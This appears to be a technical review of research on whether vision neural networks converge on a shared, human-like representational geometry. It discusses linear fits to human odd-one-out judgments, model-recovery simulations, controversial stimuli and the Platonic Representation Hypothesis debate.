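In a version of CLIP, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbor with the extra term, slightly more than with the penalty toward γI alone. Agreement with people was only marginally worse than with the fit that ignores the neighborhoods.

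Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues also used linear CKA to see which parts of the geometry had changed. They compared the gLocal version of CLIP with the original network and with the fit that ignores neighborhoods, first in the ten directions of greatest variance and then in all the others. The gLocal version resembled the fit that ignores neighborhoods in the top ten directions but was closer to the original network in the rest. So a network can take on a human-like broad arrangement and keep much of its original finer structure.

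All of these comparisons are between versions of the same network, so they don't measure convergence between different networks. But they suggest that several networks fitted this way would probably share their main directions and differ in the others. An RDM correlation between them could still be high, because it mostly reflects the directions with the greatest variance.

Human similarity judgments don't always emphasize broad categories. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider similarity in scene layout, subject position and camera angle. They argue that vision networks represent a wide range of concepts but give these visual attributes the wrong weights, and they try to correct the weights by fine-tuning networks on human judgments of image triplets. They study how this affects the networks' usefulness for other vision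 tasks, not whether it makes different networks more alike.

Their work does raise a problem for the idea that networks converge on a single human geometry. A picture of a dog on the left of a lawn resembles one of a cat in the same position if judged by layout, but a close-up portrait of a dog if judged by object category. Networks fitted to each kind of judgment might converge within their own group while the two groups moved apart. Nobody appears to have tested this.

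### Effects on other tasks

AligNet mostly improved the students' performance on ordinary vision tasks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues gave four students one labeled example per class from each of ten image collections and tested how well they classified other images. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases and fell slightly in the other 8. The students also got better at recognizing unfamiliar members of broad categories, such as dogs of breeds that weren't in the training examples. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. The SigLIP networks got slightly worse on images with noise or blur and on artistic depictions such as sketches.

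However, much of the improvement doesn't depend on human judgments. When the students had only one example per class, the unfitted teacher produced most of the gain, and fitting the teacher to human judgments added a small but statistically significant amount. Better performance on these tasks is therefore only weak evidence that the networks converged on something specifically human.

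## Simulations that test whether fitted models can be told apart

Researchers often fit several networks to the same human judgments and treat the one that predicts them best as the best model of how people see. If fitting makes the networks more alike, this ranking becomes less trustworthy. Researchers can't check the ranking on human data because they don't know the true model, but they can generate artificial judgments with a known network, run the usual comparison, and see whether that network ranks first. Researchers call this test model recovery, and Avitan and Golan ran it thousands of times on their twenty networks.

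### One simulated experiment

Suppose EfficientNet-B7 generates the artificial judgments. Avitan and Golan first fit it to the 4.5 million human choices with a full matrix W, which makes it as human-like as a linear fit can. After that, they use the human data only to set how noisy the artificial judgments are.

Human choices match the most common answer only 67.8% of the time, and the simulated choices should be equally noisy. Avitan and Golan therefore adjust the temperature T until the highest of EfficientNet's three probabilities averages 67.8% over the 1,000 triplets that many people judged. They do this for every generating network, regardless of how well it predicts human choices, so that no network is easier to recognize just because its choices are less noisy.

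Next, they draw random triplets that people never judged and sample one choice for each from EfficientNet's probabilities. If the probabilities for a triplet are 60%, 30% and 10%, the second image has a 30% chance of being chosen. Nearly all triplets in the human experiment also received only one choice.

Each of the twenty networks, including EfficientNet, then learns a new W from scratch to predict these choices. Each run uses a third of the 1,854 images for testing, about 989 for training and 247 for choosing the strength of the penalty. There are three runs, so that each image serves once as a test image. The simulation counts as a success if EfficientNet has the highest average accuracy, and as a failure if another network, such as CLIP, predicts EfficientNet's choices better.

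Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations, 30 for each of the twenty generating networks, at each of 18 training-set sizes from 50 to 4.2 million triplets. The test is easier than real research in one respect, because the true model is always among the candidates, whereas in real research the brain never is. They therefore describe successful recovery as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison.

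### How often the comparison finds the right network

| Candidates | What the comparison has to identify | Training triplets | Recovery | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 networks | The network | A few thousand | Below 20% | 5% |
| 20 networks | The network | 100,000 | Below 50% | 5% |
| 20 networks | The network | 4.2 million | Below 80% | 5% |
| 30 networks | The network | 4.2 million | About 70% | 3% |
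| 30 networks | Its training goal | 4.2 million | About 73% | 36% |
| 30 networks | Its architecture | 4.2 million | About 70% | 50% |

The results with little data are poor partly because the test sets are small. There is one test triplet for every eight training triplets, so a model trained on 4,000 triplets is tested on only 500. An accuracy measured on 500 triplets has a standard error of about two percentage points, and many of the networks differ by less than that.

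With 4.2 million training triplets, this excuse no longer works. The three test sets together contain about 1.6 million triplets, enough to detect differences of roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison still picks the wrong network in more than 120 of the 600 simulations. Recovery had also leveled off by then, so collecting more judgments of the same kind would probably not help much. (The real THINGS data provide even less. After discarding triplets that mix training and test images, about 1.3 million of the 4.5 million choices remain for training.)

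The results for training goal and architecture come from a larger set of networks, to which Avitan and Golan added ten, nine of them trained to match images with text or other kinds of data. The comparison succeeds if it picks any network with the right training goal (supervised, self-supervised or image-text) or the right architecture (convolutional or transformer). The success rates are hardly higher than for finding the exact network, although this task should be much easier. Picking the exact network also counts as a success here, so when the comparison picks a wrong network, that network seldom has the right architecture. Someone who used such a comparison to argue that human vision works more like a transformer than a convolutional network could easily be misled.

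The errors are also systematic. OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 architecture often ranks first when another network generated the choices, while EfficientNet-B7, NASNet-Large and Inception-ResNet-v2 often fail to rank first on choices they generated themselves. Four of the twenty networks have an average rank worse than second on their own choices. If these four were never recovered and the other sixteen always were, the recovery rate would be about 80%. The real pattern is probably less clear-cut, but a few networks may account for most of the errors.

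This matters for the human data, where the same CLIP network narrowly came first after a full linear fit, because first place is weaker evidence for a network that also tends to win when another network generated the choices. As a made-up example, suppose CLIP won all 30 simulations in which it generated the choices, but also 60 of the other 570. CLIP would then have generated the choices in only a third of the simulations it won.

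Still, a recovery rate of nearly 80% is about sixteen times the rate expected from random picking. If fitting had made the networks interchangeable, it would be impossible to tell from their choices which network produced them. The fitted networks must therefore still differ, including on images that the competing fits never used. The differences may be small, because with so many test triplets even a tiny one can determine which network predicts best. The failures show only that prediction accuracy is an unreliable way to detect these differences.

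### Why a network can lose on its own choices

Another network can predict EfficientNet's choices better than EfficientNet itself. If EfficientNet kept the matrix that generated the choices, this could happen only by chance, because EfficientNet would predict the most probable choice on every triplet, and no other network can do better than that on average. With enough test triplets, EfficientNet would be the most accurate even if all the fitted geometries were nearly the same.

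Convergence alone therefore can't explain the plateau. The generating network must also relearn its own matrix imperfectly. A rival then scores higher if this error lowers the generating network's accuracy more than having different features lowers the rival's. Convergence makes this more likely because it reduces the rival's disadvantage.

Adding more triplets doesn't fully solve the relearning problem, perhaps because the number of training images stays at about 989. Seventeen of the twenty networks have more features than that, which means many different matrices fit the training images equally well but make different predictions for the test images.

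However, this can't be the whole explanation, because recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with every network reduced to its 500 main directions of variation. This reduction made all the matrices the same size and ensured that there were more training images than features.

The penalty may also put some networks at a disadvantage, because it discourages changes to each network's original geometry. All the generating networks have been fitted to people, so their choices are somewhat human-like. A network like CLIP that starts close to the human geometry needs only small changes to predict such choices, while EfficientNet has to repeat a large change despite the penalty. Avitan and Golan didn't test whether the choice of penalty affects recovery.

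### What the errors correlate with

Avitan and Golan looked for network properties associated with these errors. For each simulation with 4.2 million training triplets, they subtracted each rival's accuracy from the generating network's. If EfficientNet predicted 61% of its own choices and CLIP predicted 62% of them, the gap would be −1 percentage point. They then used linear regression to relate 11,400 such gaps to five properties of the generating network and the same five of the rival. These properties included the shift, which is how much fitting to human judgments changed a network's geometry, and effective dimensionality, which is how many directions carry most of its variance.

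| Property | Coefficient for the generating network | Coefficient for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| Effective dimensionality after the fit | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Effective dimensionality before the fit | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Number of features | −0.21 | 0.26 |
| Number of parameters | 0.04 | −0.15 |

The coefficients are standardized, so 0.50 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the rival's shift goes with an increase of half a standard deviation in the gap. Only three coefficients are statistically significant: the two for the shift, and the one for the generating network's effective dimensionality after the fit. (The main text of the study gives −0.25 instead of −0.23 for the generating network's shift, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

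A network is thus harder to recover if the human fit changed it a lot or left it with many important directions. It also beats a rival more easily if the fit changed that rival a lot. The results for CLIP and EfficientNet match this pattern. CLIP had the smallest shift of the twenty networks, while EfficientNet had a large shift and the highest effective dimensionality after the fit.

The regression doesn't show that these properties cause misidentification, although Avitan and Golan call them drivers of it. The 11,400 gaps come from only twenty networks, which also differ in training, architecture and initial agreement with people. For example, networks with large shifts mostly started with poor zero-shot accuracy, so the shift could just be a sign of features that don't suit the task. A better test would vary the shift within one network, by stopping its fit to the human data at different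 points before it generates choices, and check whether recovery changes.

The result for dimensionality also depends on the measure. When Avitan and Golan used intrinsic dimensionality, which is based on distances between near neighbors, neither network's dimensionality was significant. The number of features in the generating network was significant, with a coefficient of −0.39, although equalizing the number of features hadn't improved recovery. Both shift coefficients remained significant, so the association with the shift looks more robust.

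The regression also leaves out the most obvious predictor, the similarity between the two fitted networks. If convergence makes networks hard to tell apart, pairs with more similar geometries after the fit should have smaller gaps. Avitan and Golan had already calculated these similarities for every pair, so they would be easy to add.

### Better predictions, worse identification

Restricting the fit is a simple way to make networks easier to tell apart. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with unmodified embeddings, with a diagonal W and with a narrow rectangular W. Each time, they used the same kind of fit to generate the choices and to predict them. Across this range, more flexible fits predicted human judgments better but recovered the right network less often.

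The two ends of the trade-off aren't quite comparable, though. With unmodified embeddings there is nothing to relearn, so the generating network makes the best possible prediction on every triplet, and recovery should approach 100% with enough data. The simulated choices are also less human-like. As the fit becomes more flexible, the generating networks become more alike, and the competing networks can be fitted more closely to their choices. The simulations don't separate these two effects.

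The trade-off between predicting human choices and identifying networks probably varies with how flexible the matrix is. A matrix with 30 columns predicts human choices about as well as a full one, so the full matrix's extra flexibility may make networks harder to identify without improving the predictions.

Comparing unmodified networks also has a drawback, because a network that has useful features but gives them the wrong weights would rank low. That comparison is better if the question is how a network arranges images on its own, while fitting is better for finding out which features it has.

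### The same problem without noise

Such mistakes can occur even without noise in the choices. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a similar test in which the data to predict were a network's exact activations. They were studying a practice in neuroscience, where researchers rank networks by how well they predict brain recordings. They replaced the recordings with activations from one of six architectures and used linear regression to predict up to 3,000 units in each layer from the activations of candidate networks.

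For most layers, the right architecture gave the best predictions, but for several layers in three of the networks, another architecture did better. Some layers of ResNet-18, for example, were best predicted by CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into earlier processing. ResNet-18 has no such connections, so a researcher who trusted the ranking would have wrongly concluded that it does.

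With linear CKA, which involves no fitting, the right architecture always ranked first, though some others scored nearly as high. This is consistent with the idea that flexible fitting is part of the problem, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

CKA was less reliable when Han and colleagues left the exact target out of the candidates and tried to identify only its broad type of architecture. The candidates were 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, and the scores of the two types overlapped for many layers with both CKA and linear regression. For seven layers of a large vision transformer, the CKA scores of transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly.

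Han and colleagues had thousands of exact numbers for every image, while each choice in Avitan and Golan's simulations only identifies the odd one out of three images. But Han and colleagues usually used a separately trained copy of the target architecture as the correct candidate, and two copies never have exactly the same features. Avitan and Golan used the target network itself, so it is more surprising that their correct candidate lost to other models.

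### Choosing images on which networks disagree

Avitan and Golan propose three kinds of remedy: different images, more constrained fits and different networks. A constrained fit could, for instance, limit W to the kinds of variation found between people, or require the fitted features to be nonnegative so they can't cancel one another. It could also estimate a range of plausible weights instead of one best set. Better-designed networks might need less adjustment. Avitan and Golan didn't test any of these ideas apart from the diagonal and rectangular matrices.

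The idea of using different images has received the most attention. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of "controversial stimuli", which are images or other inputs that researchers choose or create because competing models make different predictions about them. Random triplets are less efficient. If all the fitted networks predict that people will separate a candelabra from a cat and a dog, researchers can't learn which network is right by asking people about that triplet.

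Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, worked out a method for similarity judgments. It treats each model in turn as the true one and calculates

margin = (match between the model and a retrained copy of it) − (match between the model and its closest rival)

A computer then adjusts the images to maximize the average of −exp(−10 × margin) over all models. A margin of 0.2 contributes −0.14, a margin of 0 (a tie) contributes −1, and a margin of −0.1, where a rival matches better than the model's own copy, contributes −2.7. The adjustment therefore concentrates on the models that are easiest to confuse.

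*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a larger scale, using six networks with the same architecture but different training. In the study, 864 people ranked pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces looked. For one type of face, seen from the front, random pairs showed no significant differences between the six networks, but with controversial pairs, two of the networks did clearly worse than the other four.

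Simulations confirmed that the controversial faces made it easier to recover the right network. Some of this advantage may come from selection, because Guo and colleagues generated 36 sets of controversial faces for each type of face and used recovery accuracy to pick the 12 they kept. In the experiment, three networks still tied for first place across all the types, and the best network depended on the type.

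Controversial images can also show that every candidate model is wrong. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. They created 1,008 images. For each one, two of the classifiers confidently chose different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories, giving ten answers per image.

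Since the two classifiers always disagree, exactly one of them matches each answer, and their average score must be 50%. But a classifier that classified the images as people do would score well above 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched 85% to 88% of the answers. With real people, all four classifiers scored between 48.6% and 51.3%, and none was significantly better than another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so people weren't just guessing.

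This outcome is common, according to the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a coauthor of the review. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, he says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", though some are clearly less wrong than others. A ranking by accuracy on random images always has a network at the top, so it can easily hide the fact that all the networks are wrong.

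Neither of these 2026 experiments fitted the networks to human judgments, so they don't show that controversial images would solve the problem for linear fits. Golan and colleagues designed their method for models that are fixed or whose weights researchers have already estimated. If they fit a new W for each network after people have judged the controversial images, the new fits may match those judgments, and the networks' disagreement could disappear.

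Avitan and Golan write that their results favor "smarter sampling", but all the simulations they describe use random triplets. One could test the idea with the photographs they already have. After fitting all twenty networks to the human data, one could select the triplets on which the fitted networks disagree and test only on those. Recovery might improve even if each network still had to relearn its W, because the test would exclude the many triplets on which all the networks agree.

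## Observations of networks never fitted to human judgments

Networks might become more alike as they improve, without anyone fitting them to human judgments. If so, fitting could simply speed up a convergence that better training would produce anyway. The current debate about this began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different training goals, training data and even kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

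### More capable vision networks share more neighbors

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. For each photograph, they found its ten nearest neighbors in each of two networks and calculated the share the networks had in common. If four of the ten match, the photograph scores 0.4. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average over all photographs, and two unrelated networks would score about 10/999, or 0.01.

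Huh and colleagues measured capability with 19 image classification tasks. A network "solved" a task if a simple classifier trained on its embeddings reached at least 80% of the best accuracy among the 78 networks. Networks that solved many tasks shared more neighbors with one another than networks that solved few did. Huh and colleagues conclude that strong networks resemble one another, while weak ones are weak in different ways.

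But the networks also differed in architecture and training. Sixty were ResNets trained with self-supervised methods, many on synthetic images, and 17 were vision transformers trained on large collections of photographs. The weak networks may differ from one another partly because they were trained on different kinds of images, and the strong ones may be alike partly because they share an architecture and similar training data.

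Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same kind. They switched to comparing nearest neighbors because CKA also depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This matters here because the whitened RDM correlation, which showed the convergence after a linear fit, is closely related to linear CKA.

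Nearest-neighbor overlap and linear CKA can give very different scores for the same pair of networks. Suppose two networks sort 1,000 photographs into the same 20 groups of 50 but arrange the photographs within each group in unrelated ways. On average, the networks will share 10/49 of a photograph's ten nearest neighbors, a score of 0.20. If the groups account for half the variance, spread over 19 directions, and the rest is spread over 300 unshared directions in each network, linear CKA is 0.94. Conversely, two networks could have the same nearest neighbors within the groups for every photograph but place the groups quite differently.

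### Corrections for chance and network size

Most of the later work tests a bolder part of the hypothesis, that vision networks and language models converge. Researchers give a vision network 1,024 images from Wikipedia, give a language model the matching captions, and compare the two sets of embeddings. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

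In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out two ways in which larger networks can look more alike by chance. Linear CKA rises with the number of features when the number of images stays the same. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (288 for networks with 12 and 24 layers), so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

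To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images in one network, so that its embedding of a dog might be paired with the other network's embedding of a bridge. They repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, several hundred times. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of these comparisons exceed, and the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

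A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.36 becomes 0.22.

The table shows how strongly similarity to vision networks tracked the capability of the language model, as a correlation across up to 204 pairs:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbors but not on a common overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The result for linear CKA is less clear-cut than their summary suggests, since 0.45 is still a moderate correlation, but no trend remains with unbiased CKA.

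These corrections hardly affect the convergence after a linear fit. Avitan and Golan compared one fixed layer per network, so they didn't search for the best match. The number of features doesn't inflate the whitened correlation, and Gröger and colleagues found the same for an ordinary correlation between RDMs.

### Neighbors, distances and denser sets of images

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbor scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects them all, and then counts how many links two networks share. This score also rose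 with capability after the correction, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbor score was 0.97.

However, a minimum spanning tree isn't very global. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the high correlation between the two scores isn't surprising.

The test of distances by You and colleagues is more informative. In this test, a link shared by two networks counts for less if they disagree about its length. When a 10% disagreement reduced a link's credit to 39%, the average scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values, which suggests that the networks typically disagree by about 10%. That seems fairly close for a vision network and a language model. But the more strictly distances were required to match, the less the scores rose with capability. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues,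 2026) makes a similar point by ordering the criteria for agreement in a lattice, with the Platonic claim at the top and the evidence for it, neighbor overlap, near the bottom.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether networks agree even on nearest neighbors. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. When they searched 15 million images, the overlap in the ten nearest neighbors between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision network might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

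Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's vision network, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with millions of images. This is probably the strongest evidence in the debate that *vision* networks agree. These two networks learned in very different ways, and nobody fitted them to similarity judgments, but they share a good part of their fine neighborhood structure.

Vision networks can also have similar overall geometries. On ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues report rank correlations between RDMs of about 0.95 for networks of the same family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The unfitted networks in Avitan and Golan's set mostly had whitened correlations between 0.2 and 0.5. The two studies used different measures and images, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 are also much more closely related than a typical pair from Avitan and Golan's set. How much natural convergence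 one finds depends heavily on which networks one compares.

### Brain activity and local intrinsic dimension

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the networks that resemble one another also resemble the brain. Its main analysis used ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks, of which the paper lists 60 versions. A wider comparison used 20 of these, 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs (which replace convolutions with simpler linear layers) and 3 vision transformers.

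The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. Yu and colleagues reduced each network's embeddings to 300 principal components and used regularized linear regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variance in activity that the regression predicts for new images. They focused on the extrastriate body area, a region that responds to pictures of bodies. In higher visual regions like this one, the median score was about 60% of the noise ceiling.

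They compared pairs of networks in the same way, predicting each network's components from the other's and averaging the two scores. Unlike nearest neighbors and RDM correlations, regression can reweight the features. The two made-up networks that gave opposite weights to animacy and color therefore predict each other's embeddings almost perfectly, even though their RDM correlation was −0.32.

Across the ConvNeXt networks, accuracy on ImageNet, the match with brain activity, and similarity to the most accurate network in the set were all positively and significantly correlated with one another. Networks grouped by ImageNet accuracy were also more alike in the more accurate groups. The correlations weakened but remained significant when Yu and colleagues pooled all the architectures.

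They then looked for a property of the embeddings that goes along with all three, and found one in local intrinsic dimension. Like the intrinsic dimensionality in Avitan and Golan's study, it comes from the distances between near neighbors. With T₁ to T_K as an image's distances to its K nearest neighbors, the estimate is

1 / average of log(T_K/Tⱼ), for j from 1 to K − 1

In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbors tend to be at almost the same distance from it. Three neighbors at distances of 0.90, 0.95 and 1 give an estimate of 12.8 dimensions, while distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give 2.2.

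Networks with a lower local dimension were more accurate, more similar to the best network and better at predicting brain activity. Larger networks had lower values (a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of the number of parameters), and so did networks trained on more data. The relationships mostly weakened when the estimate used larger neighborhoods. But for the match with the brain, Yu and colleagues chose neighborhoods of 1,000 images in the wider comparison, against 50 for the other two relationships, so "local" means something different there.

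These results call for caution, partly because many of the 60 ConvNeXt versions are the same trained network before and after further training on ImageNet, so they are far from independent. The reference network is also a ConvNeXt, trained on image-text pairs and then on ImageNet. Local dimension did not differ systematically between architectural families, yet networks were much more similar within a family than between families, so low dimension alone can't be enough to make two networks alike.

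The training objective also affected prediction within a single architecture. A 24-layer ResMLP predicted 17.0% of the variance in the extrastriate body area after ordinary ImageNet training and 22.8% after self-supervised training. The 20 ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, all scored between 19.9% and 22.5%.

### Convergence varies from image to image

A similarity score for two networks averages over images, and the networks may agree much more on some images than on others. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, measured agreement on each image among four large vision transformers: a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, DINOv2, CLIP, and a CLIP network further trained on ImageNet.

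They used generalized Procrustes analysis to rotate each network's embeddings of the same 1,024 Wikipedia images to fit a consensus as closely as possible. An image's dispersion is the average distance between its rotated embeddings and its position in the consensus.

Dispersion among the vision networks helped predict how well they matched language models. The match was up to twice as high on the images with the lowest dispersion as on random or high-dispersion images. It also rose when Hosseini and colleagues removed the quarter of the images with the highest dispersion.

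To check that dispersion wasn't specific to these four networks, they calculated the consensus from three of them and tested whether dispersion predicted how far the fourth deviated from it. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.43, so something about an image does make networks agree, but it explains less than a fifth of the variance in the fourth network's deviation. How typical the image is may contribute. The distances aren't adjusted for how far an image lies from the average embedding, so unusual images may have high dispersion just because their embeddings are longer.

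How similar two networks appear also depends on the images used to compare them. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, self-supervised networks are less similar to one another on a given dataset than image-text networks are, but their similarities to other networks change less from one dataset to another. The paper's proposed explanation is that image-text and supervised networks learn particular categories, which matter only for datasets that contain them.

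This makes it risky to generalize from the 1,854 THINGS photographs. Networks might happen to agree easily on these images once their features have human-like weights. Calculating each image's dispersion before and after a linear fit would show whether the fit increases agreement between networks on most images or mainly on a few.

### Why natural and imposed convergence can differ

The studies measure different things in different networks:

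| Study | Networks | What the comparison uses | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | 78 vision networks | Ten nearest neighbors | Capability |
| Gröger and colleagues | 204 vision-language pairs | Neighbors and whole geometry | Capability, mainly of the language model |
| Yu and colleagues | Mostly ConvNeXt | Prediction of one network's features from another's | ImageNet accuracy |
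| Hosseini and colleagues | Four vision transformers | Distance from a consensus | The image |
| Avitan and Golan | 20 vision networks | Whole geometry | Fit to human judgments |

The results are therefore compatible. Better networks can learn more of the same features in training, which raises the scores that Yu and colleagues report, and still weight those features differently, which keeps their RDM correlations low. A linear fit to human judgments would then make the weights more alike. This reading is plausible but untested, because no study has applied all these measures to the same networks before and after a fit.

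A correlation between networks' similarity to people and their similarity to one another does not show that the first causes the second. If networks move toward some other geometry that partly resembles the human one, they will usually become more similar both to people and to one another. Larger or more varied training data could also separately increase accuracy, similarity to people and similarity to other networks.

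Fitting networks to human judgments is closer to an experiment, because it deliberately changes how closely they match people, and they become more similar to each other as a result. This shows that a human target can make networks more alike, but not that ordinary training does so through the same mechanism.

### Is it the same common geometry?

Huh and colleagues make a specific proposal for where natural convergence leads. They show that, under idealized conditions, certain self-supervised methods learn embeddings whose inner products satisfy

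inner product of a and b = log[P(a given b) / P(a)] + constant

Here P(a) is how often a occurs overall, and P(a given b) is how often it occurs near b. If a makes up 1% of all observations but 4% of those near b, the logarithm of the ratio is log 4, or 1.39. The common geometry would thus reflect which things occur together, and human judgments don't appear in the formula. Still, when Huh and colleagues arranged colors by how often they occur near each other in photographs, the result roughly matched how people perceive differences between colors. For objects, co-occurrence and human judgments could easily differ, since a dog and a leash occur together but few people would call them similar.

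Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share structure but reject the claim that this structure reveals a fundamental level of reality. All the training data come from human activity on Earth, which may explain the shared structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns more generally that proponents of the Platonic hypothesis may be mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. If Ramidi and Scharp are right, stronger networks could develop a more human-like geometry simply because people choose what to photograph and how to describe it.

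The evidence so far points to a partial overlap between the two geometries. In its favor, the dimensions that many unfitted networks share predict human choices better than the dimensions specific to one network, as Mahner, Lam and colleagues found. But if capable networks were already heading for the human geometry, they should do well on odd-one-out judgments without a fit, and often they don't. DINOv2 scores only 41% on THINGS, and Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Local dimension doesn't fit the idea well either. It falls as networks improve, but in Avitan and Golan's set a similar estimate averaged about 25 both before and after the linear fit. (They used far fewer images, with one photograph per object type, so the values aren't directly comparable.)

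A direct test would correlate the difference between the RDMs of a strong and a weak network from the same family with the difference between a network's RDMs after and before fitting. A clear correlation would mean that fitting moves networks in the direction that better training already takes them. The weak network and the fitted network have to be different, because subtracting the same starting RDM both times would produce a correlation of 0.5 even if all three RDMs were unrelated and had equal variance.

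The test should use new photographs, with several per object type, and include a fit to a nonhuman target for comparison. If that fit moved networks just as far toward the stronger networks, the overlap would have little to do with human judgments.

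## What counts as a model's own representation after the fit

Avitan and Golan write that fitting networks to human choices moves them toward a shared geometry, "eroding their 'individuality.'" Whether this is true depends on what one counts as a network's own representation. It could mean:

- the geometry of the network's unmodified features
- the range of geometries that a permitted readout, such as a linear fit, can extract from those features
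- the features themselves and the computations behind them, which determine how the network responds to new images

### What a linear fit changes and what it leaves alone

A linear fit learns a matrix W and leaves the network itself unchanged, so the geometries of the networks' original embeddings are as different as they were before the fit. The geometries that converge are those of the embeddings after each network's matrix is applied.

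The range of geometries also mostly survives. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of two images, their squared distance after the fit is

(xᵢ − xⱼ) WWᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

For a network with 1,024 features, WWᵀ has 524,800 independent entries, while the THINGS images have about 1.7 million pairwise distances. Different choices of W can therefore produce many geometries, but not every possible one. Applying an invertible W to the features leaves the set of possible geometries unchanged, because a second matrix can undo the first, but a W that drops some directions makes the set smaller.

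Convergence after a fit shows that each network's family of geometries includes one close to the human geometry. The families could still differ everywhere else. If a network has more features than there are images, its family may include every possible geometry of the THINGS images, so convergence is informative about the network only when tested on new images.

The fit doesn't change a network's features or computations. Suppose two networks separate animals from furniture in every THINGS photograph, but one relies on fur and the other on faces. After a fit, they might have the same geometry, but the first would place a photograph of a fur-covered chair near the animals and the second would place it near the furniture. In the simulated model comparisons, fitted networks could still be recognized from their choices far more often than chance, which suggests that such differences are real.

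Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the network's weights, so it can change all three. AligNet, the method of Muttenthaler and colleagues, uses both procedures. Leaving out the teacher's matrix and offset restores its original representation, but recovering a student's requires a copy saved before fine-tuning.

"Eroding individuality" therefore fairly describes the fitted geometries, but not the networks Avitan and Golan studied. It could be literally true of fine-tuned networks.

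### The same choices for different reasons

An overall score can hide differences in what a representation consists of. Mahner and colleagues treated the classifier VGG-16 like a participant in the odd-one-out experiment, computing its choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then used VICE to break down the network's choices and the human ones into underlying dimensions, and found 70 for the network and 68 for people.

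The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. When Mahner and colleagues matched each human dimension with the most similar network dimension, the highest correlation was 0.80 and the rest declined gradually. Even good matches differed. In one pair that seemed to be about animals, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh.

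Each dimension's importance to a choice was measured by removing that dimension alone and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed, across 10 million triplets. For people, the most important dimension was usually about meaning, while for the network it was more often about appearance or a mixture of the two. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on very different dimensions.

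Mahner and colleagues studied unmodified embeddings, so their results don't show how much of this mismatch would remain after a linear fit. A fit could increase the weight of meaning relative to appearance. It could also remove the cages from the animal dimension, but only if other features in the network distinguish cages from animals.

Brain research has a similar problem. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second clips. For most brain regions, several very different networks tied for first place, meaning their average scores fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best network's score.

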